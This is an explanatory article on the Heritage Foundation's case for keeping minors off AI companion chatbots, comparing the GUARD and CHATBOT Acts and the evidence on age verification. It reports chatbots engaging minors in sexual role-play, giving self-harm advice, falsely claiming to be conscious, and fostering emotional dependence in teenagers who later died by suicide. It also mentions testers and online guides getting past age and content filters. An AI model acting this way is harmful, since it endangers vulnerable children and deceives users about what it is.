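# The Heritage Foundation's push to protect children from AI companion chatbots

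## AI companions, the Heritage Foundation and the bills in Congress

The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2025 its authors began to argue that the law should keep people under 18 off AI companions, which are chatbots built to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Two bills in the US Senate address the same problem. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act would leave the decision to parents. Heritage disagrees with free-market groups that are often its allies about age checks, bans and whether Congress should override state AI laws.

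### What an AI companion is

A general assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions, drafts text and writes code, while a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika offers conversation with a character as the product. Slides from WaTech (2025), Washington state's technology agency, list the usual features of a companion: it retains the user's history, expresses something like emotion and keeps up a personal dialogue over time. The American Action Forum's *AI Companions* defines a companion more briefly, as an application designed to converse in ways that simulate emotional support.

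Legislators need a more exact definition. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill quoted in the WaTech slides, covered systems that simulate "a sustained humanlike relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system had to do all three to be covered.

General assistants also remember their users and talk about personal matters. A student can use the same assistant to do algebra and to confide in. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, an industry group partly funded by Google, wrote that one would be "hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit" the California definition, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. He exaggerates, because a tool has to meet every part of the definition and many never raise the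 user's feelings unprompted. But an assistant that ends an answer by asking how the user is holding up comes close to meeting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

Companies also have a financial stake in the wording. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. In a California Assembly analysis of another chatbot bill, the state's broadband and video association objects that existing California law defines "companion chatbot" too broadly, and asks for New York's definition instead.

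A bill can define an AI companion by what its maker designed it to do or by how it behaves in conversation, and the sponsors of the GUARD Act have tried both. A definition based on design may miss an assistant that a lonely child treats as a friend, while one based on behavior may cover a homework tool once the child starts talking to it about something else.

### The Heritage Foundation and its technology center

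Heritage was founded in 1973 and became known for *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy manual it prepared for the incoming Reagan administration. It later organized Project 2025, the plan for a second Trump term. For most of its history it supported low taxes, light regulation and a social conservatism centered on the family. Its economic and social positions rarely conflicted over technology until conservatives began to see large technology companies as a threat to children. Heritage's work on the subject is done by its Tech Policy Center, which was renamed the Center for Technology and the Human Person in 2025; for a time bylines carried either name. Staff often write about chatbots under their own names, in op-eds and commentaries that do not by themselves commit Heritage to a position. A separate organization, Heritage Action for America, does the lobbying.

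### How the subject reached Congress

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

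Reports about Meta extended concern from a start-up to the largest platforms. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. In August Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The document is stronger evidence than the test accounts because it shows what Meta's own rules allowed, rather than what a determined tester could provoke.

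Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation of Meta the next day. On September 16, 2025, the Judiciary subcommittee he chairs heard from Garcia and two other parents. One of them was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died in April after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. It is a general assistant, so a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered it.

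### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act (S. 3062) on October 28, 2025. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), he called for "bright-line rules". Four senators, three of them Democrats, joined him at the start, and the bill had nineteen cosponsors by the following May.

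On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee approved a substitute for the October text, an amendment that replaces a bill's entire wording. The May 11, 2026 print of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains both versions in full, and Hawley's proposal is also available separately as the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Townhall reported the vote as 22-0. It also described the bill as prohibiting chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18, but both versions would still allow minors to use chatbots that are not companions.

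In the October text a companion is a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. That is a design test, and a loose one, since almost any friendly chatbot gives human-like responses. The substitute turns to behavior. The chatbot must act "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and it must also meet one of two conditions:

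- it persistently suggests affection or attachment toward the user, or engages in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures;
- it keeps up a persistent persona and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The Character.AI persona that Setzer talked to would clearly qualify. ChatGPT is harder to classify. A teenager who tells it about a breakup has made an emotional disclosure, so its status would depend on whether a sympathetic reply "simulates" emotional interaction. The substitute is narrower than the October text, but it leaves unclear whether a product that acts as a companion only some of the time is covered.

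Both versions exclude a service from the definition of a chatbot if its replies are limited to their context and it cannot go beyond a narrow purpose. The bill would not cover an airline's booking assistant, but it would cover a general assistant, even if people rarely use it for company.

The largest change concerns age checks. Under the October text, everyone in the United States would need an account and proof of age to use any covered chatbot. Companies would freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after an age check. The substitute keeps these requirements, including the freeze and periodic re-checks, but applies them only to AI companions. Adults would still have to prove they are adults to use one.

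Under both versions, ticking a box or typing a birth date is not enough to verify a user's age. The October text names government identification and allows other reliable methods. The substitute also accepts age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a device's operating system already holds, if it derives from verified identification, so a company would not need to collect a passport scan itself. It could not hire a verification firm tied to a "covered nation", a category in US defense law that includes China and Russia. Both versions require companies to encrypt the age data and keep it no longer than necessary, and forbid them to sell or share it.

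If an age check shows that a user is under 18, the company must block that user from its AI companions. This clause is nearly identical in the two versions. It has no exception for parental consent and applies equally to 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

The disclosure rules cover every chatbot and users of every age. A chatbot must state at the start of each conversation that it is not human. The October text would also have required this notice every 30 minutes, but the substitute does not. A chatbot may not present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. It must also tell users, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

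The criminal provisions also cover all chatbots, but the committee narrowed the crimes while raising the fines. The October text would have made it an offense to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. A second offense covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. The substitute raises the maximum fine for each offense from $100,000 to $250,000. It drops design and development, so only those who make a chatbot publicly available are liable. The sexual offense requires actual sexual engagement or material rather than a risk of solicitation, and the suicide and violence offense is limited to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors.

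Breaking the age-check, ban and disclosure rules would carry civil penalties with the same maximums. The US attorney general would enforce the rules, and state attorneys general could sue for injunctions. The committee also removed an express grant of subpoena authority to the US attorney general and barred the office from writing regulations that go beyond the Act's requirements.

Under the bill, state laws survive if they are "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal law, so a state could set stricter rules. This could matter widely, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

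Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion bill on the day of the committee vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) keeps the October wording, with age checks for all chatbots and fines of $100,000, so support for "the GUARD Act" can mean support for either of two rather different bills.

### The CHATBOT Act

Two days before that vote, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which avoids defining a companion by covering open-ended chatbots in general. It makes exceptions for customer service, business tools and educational products. A child under 13 could use a covered chatbot only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's consent and, without a family account, would be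 locked into the most protective settings.

A parent could use a family account to limit hours, switch off notifications and purchases, restrict the chatbot's memory and read the full record of the child's conversations. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the law with state attorneys general. States could give children greater protection, as they could under the GUARD Act.

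| | GUARD Act (Senate substitute, April 2026) | CHATBOT Act (as introduced, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All users of AI companions, with a ban for those under 18 | Users under 18 of services whose primary function is a chatbot, companion or not |
| Who decides | Congress, with no exception for parents | Parents |
| What is checked | That the user is an adult, by identification or another reliable method | That a parent has consented; no age check required |

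The CHATBOT Act's weak point is that its duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when a reasonable person would have known it from the circumstances. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 and gives no other sign of being a child could go unprotected. The words "primary function" may leave another gap, because the April text would seem to exclude chatbots inside social networks, the kind that brought Meta into the debate.

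The Commerce Committee amended the bill before approving it. According to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and alert the parents if there is a family account.

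### Where the bills stand

The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, 2026. The Commerce Committee advanced the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Both bills appear to be still waiting for a full Senate vote as of December 2026, though the latest reporting on the Senate's plans dates from mid-November.

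Heritage is not on the lists of supporters that the sponsors published. In *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's office listed supporters including the Family Research Council and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, but presented the list as incomplete. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* names eighteen groups, including the conservative America First Policy Institute and American Principles Project. Heritage's absence from these lists is weak evidence of its position, but it does mean that support from other conservative groups cannot be treated as support from Heritage.

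The House passed its own children's online safety package on June 29, but its future was unclear because the Senate's versions of some measures differed, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). By November, senators were looking to attach child safety measures to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that the Senate's draft package of amendments included a bill by Hawley and Richard Durbin to let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. She mentions no plan to include either chatbot bill. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

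## Heritage's case for keeping minors off AI companions

One of Heritage's earliest public statements on companions came from Wesley Hodges, then acting director of its technology center. In a May 2025 episode of the *Heritage Explains* podcast, he responded to *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on sexual role-play by Meta's chatbots. Dupré's *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety* quotes him as saying it was "ridiculous" to think that Americans "can rely on these apps without safeguards". According to Dupré, Hodges and Heritage framed their criticism of Meta in terms of parental rights. That framing does not by itself support a ban, because parental rights would also let a parent allow a chatbot.

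Three months later, two of his colleagues went further in *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* (Tutor and Dorsey, 2025), calling for mandatory age verification on every companion chatbot. Annie Chestnut Tutor is a policy analyst at the technology center, and Autumn Dorsey was a visiting research assistant at Heritage. They wrote the piece under their own names for newspaper syndication.

### From attachment to age checks

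Tutor and Dorsey begin by arguing that companions, unlike customer-service bots and office tools, are designed to create a deep emotional bond through memory, personalized messages, shared photos and voice calls. They say a child who substitutes this bond for human friendship gets a distorted idea of intimacy, empathy and trust. On this view, a companion could do harm even if it never said anything obscene.

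Better filters would not satisfy Heritage, because it sees a child's attachment to the chatbot as a harm in itself and wants children kept away from the product. Character.AI added a suicide-prevention pop-up that certain keywords trigger, but Heritage replies that a pop-up does nothing about emotional dependence. It also points out that online guides explain how to get around the company's content filters.

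Tutor and Dorsey next claim that children's developing brains are "uniquely susceptible" to unhealthy attachments of this kind, though they cite no research for it. The American Psychological Association makes a similar claim more carefully. In a June 2025 health advisory, quoted in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, the association found that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent. It added that they may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding.

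Tutor and Dorsey write that Meta deliberately loosened its chatbots' guardrails to make the bots as addictive as possible. In Dupré's slightly different reading of the *Journal* report, Mark Zuckerberg knew the guardrails might fail and released the bots anyway because he feared losing ground in the market. Either account would support regulation, but only Tutor and Dorsey claim that addiction was the aim. Their other main example is xAI, whose Grok app offered an anime companion that undressed as a reward for friendly behavior. Users only had to enter a birth year to unlock its explicit setting.

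They also state as fact, without citing a source, that Meta trained its AI on 109,000 hours of scraped pornography. Meta has denied a film company's allegation that it used pirated pornography for training.

The paper's survey of app-store age ratings is more useful. In Apple's store, BuddyQ and Scarlet AI were rated 4+, Tolan and Nomi were in a group rated 12+ or Teen, and Character.AI and Replika were rated 17+. Google's ratings ran from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The authors say there are hundreds of these apps, but they name ten and don't explain how they chose them. Ten are enough to show that the stores had no common standard, though the survey doesn't measure how many children used the apps or what happened to those who did.

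Tutor and Dorsey end by comparing companions with social media. They argue that governments left social media platforms to regulate themselves, and anxiety, depression and isolation rose among the young. They want states and Congress to act before companions repeat the pattern, and they treat the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old Character.AI user, as settling the case against voluntary standards. Character.AI later stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, in November 2025. It did so without a new law, but after lawsuits and while a bill was pending in the Senate, which suggests that the company acts only under such pressure.

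### Chatbots in the classroom

Two days after the article appeared, Tutor applied the same reasoning to schools. The US Education Department had proposed in July 2025 to let some of its grants support AI in teaching. In a formal comment letter, the Heritage Foundation (2025) asked the department to remove funding for virtual teaching assistants and tutors. Tutor signed the letter on behalf of the center and used the words "Heritage urges", so it commits the institution more than a newspaper article does. However, the letter concerns grant rules, and Heritage does not use it to request a law on companions sold to the public.

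In the letter, Tutor welcomed software that finds gaps in a student's learning, tools that relieve teachers of paperwork, and courses that teach how AI works. Tutor objected specifically to machines that converse with children, who in Tutor's view need human contact.

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Tutor and Butcher, 2026) expanded the letter into a research paper that March. Its co-author Jonathan Butcher is acting director of Heritage's education policy center. The letter had asked the department to "eliminate" proposals for chatbot tutors, but Tutor and Butcher ask officials to "restrict" them and to study their effects before schools adopt them widely. They write that any chatbot tutor that schools permit should be unable to start or continue a conversation and should be trained only on what a particular subject or grade requires.

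Tutor and Butcher say some chatbots might be acceptable, for example one that answers a search query with information and sources or helps a student navigate a website, or one trained only on algebra that sets and answers algebra problems. They say a child should not be able to form "an emotional bond or a pseudo relationship" with either. They argue that even these tools should be a last resort, because struggling or disabled students are the ones who most need a teacher in the room.

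Taken literally, the limits on training data that Tutor and Butcher ask for would rule out nearly every chatbot tutor built on a modern language model. Such models learn to follow a student's question by training on enormous amounts of ordinary text. A model trained on algebra alone would probably not understand a 12-year-old who typed that the second step made no sense. A developer could instead instruct a general model to discuss only algebra, but its training data would still be too broad. The remaining options would be closer to a search box or older drill software.

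Most of the cited harms come from companions and general chatbots, so extending the case to tutors requires a separate argument. The best one is that children do not keep schoolwork and companionship separate when they use chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article about research by the British regulator Ofcom, describes how a child may start with a homework question and end up telling the chatbot about a problem with a friend. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT also began with schoolwork.

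The paper's other main reason concerns thinking rather than attachment. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Participants who had first written unaided did better when they later switched to ChatGPT, which Tutor and Butcher take as a sign that children should learn to work without AI first. That may be right, but the participants were adults at universities, and only 18 returned for the session in which they switched. The experiment also does not show whether a child will become attached to a chatbot.

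### The pro-family view of technology

The writers behind Heritage's present position judge a technology by its effect on family life, whereas older conservative arguments about technology mostly concerned markets, censorship and national strength. In January 2025 the religious magazine *First Things* published a declaration called "A Future for the Family: A New Technology Agenda for the Right". Catholic News Agency reported 28 signatories, including the political theorist Patrick Deneen and the legal philosopher Robert P. George. Heritage sponsored the wider initiative with the Institute for Family Studies, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and the Foundation for American Innovation.

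The declaration's signatories warn that new technology could take the place of human beings and leave families without a practical or even a biological purpose, though they say policy can prevent this. An AI companion fits the warning unusually well because its maker offers it as a substitute for a friend or partner. For someone who accepts the declaration, a companion that works perfectly could be worse than a clumsy one, because a child would have less reason to leave it. A free-market conservative might instead see a willing customer and a product with some defects.

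The same outlook also gives parents authority over their children's upbringing, which can conflict with the goal of keeping minors off companions. Suppose a mother decides that her shy 16-year-old may practice conversation with a companion. Respect for parents suggests that the law should let her decide, as the CHATBOT Act would. But if the companion damages the child's capacity for friendship, her consent does not undo the damage, and the GUARD Act's flat ban looks more reasonable. Tutor and Dorsey lean toward a ban. They call companion apps inappropriate for children and propose no exception for parents who disagree.

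Two other Heritage authors, Swanson and Richards (2026), are more hopeful. In *Technology and the Human Person*, they suggest that an AI app may soon tutor children "with seemingly infinite patience and personalization". Tutor and Butcher had asked for strict limits on that kind of product three months earlier. Swanson and Richards also warn that AI could destroy education if it replaces reading, writing and thinking, a worry the two papers share. The papers disagree about whether a patient chatbot is a promising teacher or a likely source of attachment.

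### How strong is the evidence?

The best direct evidence about the products comes from tests that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, ran with Stanford University researchers. The testers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and concluded in April 2025 that no one under 18 should use such companions. According to Tutor and Butcher's summary, the testers found it easy to get past age restrictions and draw out sexual and harmful exchanges. The companions also gave advice on self-harm and regularly claimed to be real and conscious.

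The testers went looking for failures, so these tests show what the products would do when a user pushed them, not how often an ordinary teenager receives such a reply. Looking for failures is a sound way to test safety, and a company could hardly defend a chatbot that coaches self-harm by pointing out that most children never ask. But the results cannot support an estimate of how many children AI companions have hurt.

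Estimates of how many children use AI companions vary with the question asked. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. About half used one a few times a month or more, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Politicians have exaggerated what such figures show. In the release from Senator Josh Hawley's office that announced the GUARD Act, Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship", which is a much stronger claim than that they had tried a companion once. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* cites a survey in which 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, and another report that put use for companionship at 15%, which would still be a large number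 of children.

Heritage's claim that chatbots make people lonelier rests on a 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voice modes and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Both the 2025 letter and the 2026 paper say that heavy use "increased" these feelings.

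The study does not establish that. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. No group went without a chatbot, all the participants were adults, and ChatGPT is not sold as a companion. The result is weak evidence for a claim about children, but the harm may well be real, and the result is a reason to study lonely teenagers who use companions heavily.

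Heritage's references make the evidence harder to check than it should be. In both documents, the only note for the loneliness study cites a page on AI trends by the Global Wellness Institute, a wellness-industry nonprofit, instead of the study. The Common Sense and Stanford tests have no separate note, and the same page could not have included their results when first posted, because it is dated April 2, 2025, and the results came out at the end of that month. For the claim that youth anxiety and depression "directly correlate" with social media, both documents cite Tutor and Dorsey's newspaper article, which cites nothing. The essay experiment is an exception, since the 2025 letter cited a *Time* article about it and the 2026 paper added the original.

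Specialists who want regulation have been more cautious about how much is known. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told the Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots could do severe psychological harm to the young, but also that the technology was shaping their minds "in ways we are only beginning to understand" (Prinstein, 2025). Virginia legislators sent two chatbot bills, one of them about companions and minors, to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends regulating design features rather than content and requiring companies to disclose more, so as to "build the evidence base". That recommendation suggests that the effects of companions on young people in general are not yet well established.

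Tests and internal company rules show that chatbots have produced sexual and dangerous material for minors, or had permission to. The evidence for this is stronger than for the claim Heritage emphasizes most. A legislature could penalize that material and leave companions otherwise available. A complete ban depends more on the argument about attachment, where the research on children is much thinner. Tutor and Dorsey could fairly answer that governments waited for better studies on social media too, and that a child loses little by going without a companion in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument from precaution, but it is a weaker claim than their statement that the harm is already "real, documented, and happening now", which holds for individual cases but not yet for children as a group.

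### What Heritage has said about the GUARD Act

Searches turn up no Heritage endorsement of the GUARD Act and no Heritage testimony on chatbots. The closest document is a memo to Congress dated November 26, 2025, four weeks after Hawley introduced the bill. Tutor (2025), in *How Congress Can Protect Children from Predatory Social Media and Pornography Platforms*, asks Congress to pass five other bills:

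- the App Store Accountability Act, which would require a parent's consent for each app a minor downloads;
- the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media and end personalized recommendations for those under 17;
- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require parental controls and restrict addictive features for users 16 and younger;
- an update of the 1998 children's privacy law, known as COPPA 2.0, which would extend its protection from age 12 to age 16;
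- the SCREEN Act, which would require age verification on pornography sites.

The memo leaves out the GUARD Act partly because it is about social media and pornography sites, which the act does not specifically address. But Tutor does discuss chatbots, noting that Apple rated Meta's AI app 13+ while Google rated it suitable for everyone, and uses such differences to argue for the app-store bill. That bill would still let a parent approve a companion app for a child. On social media, Tutor goes further than the bills do, writing that Heritage "would support the policy merits" of barring everyone under 16 or 18. So Heritage does not reject age bans in principle, although the memo carries the usual notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the institution's views.

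The only Heritage testimony the memo mentions is from Kara Frederick, a former director of the technology center, who appeared before a House subcommittee in April 2024 at a hearing on children's online safety and data privacy. When the Senate took up chatbots in September 2025, other family-policy groups submitted material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) includes testimony from Dawn Hawkins of the Digital Childhood Alliance and an AI survey from the Institute for Family Studies.

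The sponsors' announcements quote other groups. Hawley's October 2025 release includes a statement from RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, and the April 2026 release from the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee has four more, including one from the Alliance for a Better Future. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that more than 60 organizations support the bill, so most of them are not quoted in these releases.

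Heritage also does not appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), although groups could back both bills, as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation did. The collection is not a very careful record, since its statement from the Abundance Institute praises a different bill about government pressure over online speech.

The Institute for Family Studies, one of Heritage's partners in the 2025 family initiative, has been much more direct. In Compact's *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, the institute's Jared Hayden praises the GUARD Act by name. He argues that state laws protecting children from chatbots don't make clear how a company would know that a user is a minor, and that the bill solves this by requiring companion providers to check.

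Heritage had a good opportunity to say the same in June 2026. The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill without opposition, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) had just named Bret Swanson director of its technology center. Three weeks later, Swanson and Jay Richards, a Heritage vice president, published a broad survey of AI policy questions. They call the threats to children the "most worrisome" and list addictive content, pornography and damage to healthy relationships. They favor more power for parents and "age-appropriate limits" but mention neither AI companions nor the GUARD Act. They also warn policymakers against acting first and asking questions later.

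## The dispute over age checks and a ban for minors

An age limit on AI companions works only if a company can tell a 15-year-old from an adult. Heritage published its fullest argument that companies can do this in March 2025, in *Age Verification* (Tutor, 2025). The paper deals with pornography sites and social media and does not discuss chatbots. Tutor and Dorsey extended the demand for age checks to AI companions that August.

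### Heritage's argument for age verification

Most websites rely on age attestation, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Tutor calls this a "fig leaf" that protects companies from liability. Social media platforms officially exclude children under 13, yet Tutor cites a Common Sense Media report that 68% of them use social media. Parents can install filters, but Tutor argues that these miss some pornography, block some legitimate medical information and can cost $10 to $20 a month. A filter for obscene content also doesn't stop a 10-year-old from opening a social media account.

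Tutor describes several ways to check a user's age instead:

- Instagram sends a video selfie to Yoti, a British company whose software estimates age from the face, and both companies then delete the image.
- The betting sites FanDuel and DraftKings ask for a name, birth date, home address, phone number, email address and the last four digits of a Social Security number, which they verify.
- In Louisiana, a pornography site can request a temporary code, which the visitor enters into LA Wallet, an app that holds a digital driver's license. If the visitor agrees, the app tells the site only whether the visitor is old enough.

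The Louisiana method would suit a companion app best because the app would never learn the user's name. However, Tutor does not discuss what the wallet's operator might record, and many people have no such wallet.

LA Wallet's founder put the cost of an age check at 10 cents. One round of checks for a companion app with a million users would cost $100,000, which is trivial for Meta but not for a small developer. Apple wants the platforms to check ages, while Meta wants the app stores to do it. Tutor would require both to do so and would hold every company in the chain liable.

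On privacy, Tutor wants the law to let companies collect only the data that an age check requires, make them delete it, and forbid them to share sensitive data without consent. Tutor answers the objection that users would lose their anonymity by saying that websites already track them through cookies and IP addresses. This answer is only partly convincing, because a driver's license attaches a legal name to an account that may contain months of confessions, while an advertising profile may suggest only that the user is about 30.

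Heritage also commissioned J.L. Partners to survey 1,001 parents who used filters. *Parents’ Survey* (Tutor, 2025) published the results that October. With a filter running, 17% said their child had come across pornography by accident and 15% said their child had accessed it on purpose. Another 32% said their child could use unfiltered devices outside the home.

These answers support Tutor's claim that filters are unreliable, but the summary exaggerates them. According to the summary, 48% of parents admit that filters block obscene content "rarely or only some of the time". In the detailed results, 51% said their filter always worked, 42% said most of the time, 6% said some of the time and 1% said never. The 48% seems to combine "most of the time" with "some of the time". About 7% of the answers fit Tutor's description.

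Parents may also have been guessing, since those with children aged four to six reported accidental exposure exactly as often as those with children aged 16 to 18. The survey did not cover chatbots, but companion chatbots are probably harder to filter than pornography sites because the harmful text appears within a private conversation.

### How accurate is a face scan?

Tutor cites Yoti's claim that its software estimates 99.65% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 23. At that rate, if a companion app admitted anyone who appeared to be 23 or older and asked everyone else for further proof of age, the scan would let in 3 or 4 of every 1,000 teenagers who tried it.

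The app sets the threshold at 23 rather than 18 because the software is often wrong by a year or two. A 19-year-old who looks 19 therefore fails the scan and must prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. In newer figures from Yoti (2025), a threshold of 24 admitted fewer than 1% of 18-year-olds and about 9% of 20-year-olds, so the scan rarely replaces a document for people just over the age limit.

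The average for all teenagers also doesn't show that 17-year-olds are the hardest to screen. With the age threshold set at 23, Yoti's newer software admitted 0.73% of the 17-year-olds in the test but none of the 14-year-olds.

All these figures come from Yoti, which sells the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs an independent test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and is regularly updated. Its August 2025 results for Yoti's latest entry were much worse than Yoti's own.

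| True age | Admitted with the bar at 25, Yoti | Admitted with the bar at 25, Hanaoka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 0.07% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 0.38% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 4.70% | 24.2% |

In the government test, 67 of every 1,000 17-year-olds would get in, compared with one or two in Yoti's test. Girls passed far more often than boys.

Yoti blames the errors NIST found on the photographs, which were small pictures taken in immigration offices. Yoti trains and tests its software on phone selfies. A companion app would also use selfies, so NIST's figures probably overstate the errors it would have. Yoti also reports that an outside certifier using phone images found an average error of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds, close to Yoti's own result. But an average error does not show how many 17-year-olds would pass the check, and NIST did not test what happens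 when a teenager wears a disguise or holds up someone else's photograph.

Later results are hard to compare with these. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog's software had the lowest rate of wrongly admitted users in May 2026, at 1.7% with the age threshold set at 25. Several products had scored below that on one of NIST's 2025 measures, so the new rate is probably a different measure.

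The Australian Government concluded from an independent trial of more than 60 tools from 48 vendors that age checks are practical and effective. However, the trial's report, as quoted by Biometric Update, describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit. A face scan would stop most 13-year-olds, unlike a typed birth date. But face scans are least reliable for 16- and 17-year-olds, so a company that wants to keep them out will have to ask many young adults for documents.

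### The free-market case against the GUARD Act

R Street, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, accepts that chatbots have encouraged some troubled young people toward suicide. Its paper *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that supporters of a ban look only at a small number of terrible cases and ignore what young people gain. R Street wants the government to inform parents instead. One bill it favors, the AWARE Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission produce educational material about companions.

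The libertarian Reason Foundation is more worried about surveillance. Its paper *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* warns that the age checks would create "a national identity database of every chatbot user". It also objects to prosecuting developers for creating a risk of harm rather than for causing harm, and calls for legal protection for developers who test their products and fix problems.

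Longe (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts in *Josh Hawley's AI Bill Is Safety Theater* that determined teenagers will get around the ban and end up on services with no crisis protocols or content filters. In *The Bottom-Up Case for Regulating AI Chatbots*, Longe's colleague Loesel (2026) prefers the SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill that regulates how chatbots treat minors. The bill would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is an AI, offer crisis contacts if they mention suicide and suggest a break after three hours. Loesel concedes that the bill's vaguer duty to have "reasonable policies" on subjects such as sex and gambling could lead companies to check ages anyway.

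The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, make many of the same objections. Neither is a conservative organization.

Much of this criticism addresses the October 2025 text rather than the substitute that the Judiciary Committee approved in April 2026. The Reason Foundation objects to the half-hourly notices and the crime of designing a risky chatbot, but the committee removed both. Writing five days after the vote, Longe still describes age checks for every chatbot. These criticisms do apply to the House bill, which keeps the October wording.

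### Does the ban reach ordinary assistants?

EFF gives the example of a homework helper that says "good question" before explaining an algebra problem. It argues that this could count as encouraging "interpersonal" interaction under the October definition, and that a company facing large fines would block minors rather than take the risk. In the *Reason* article *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks*, Brown (2026) says the definition covers any chatbot with a friendly tone.

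When Senator Cruz raised a similar concern in committee, Hawley replied that the bill does not ban all chatbots for minors but stops them from pushing sexual material or encouraging self-harm. Brown calls this answer disingenuous. It is at least incomplete, because the bill would also keep minors off companions that never discuss either subject.

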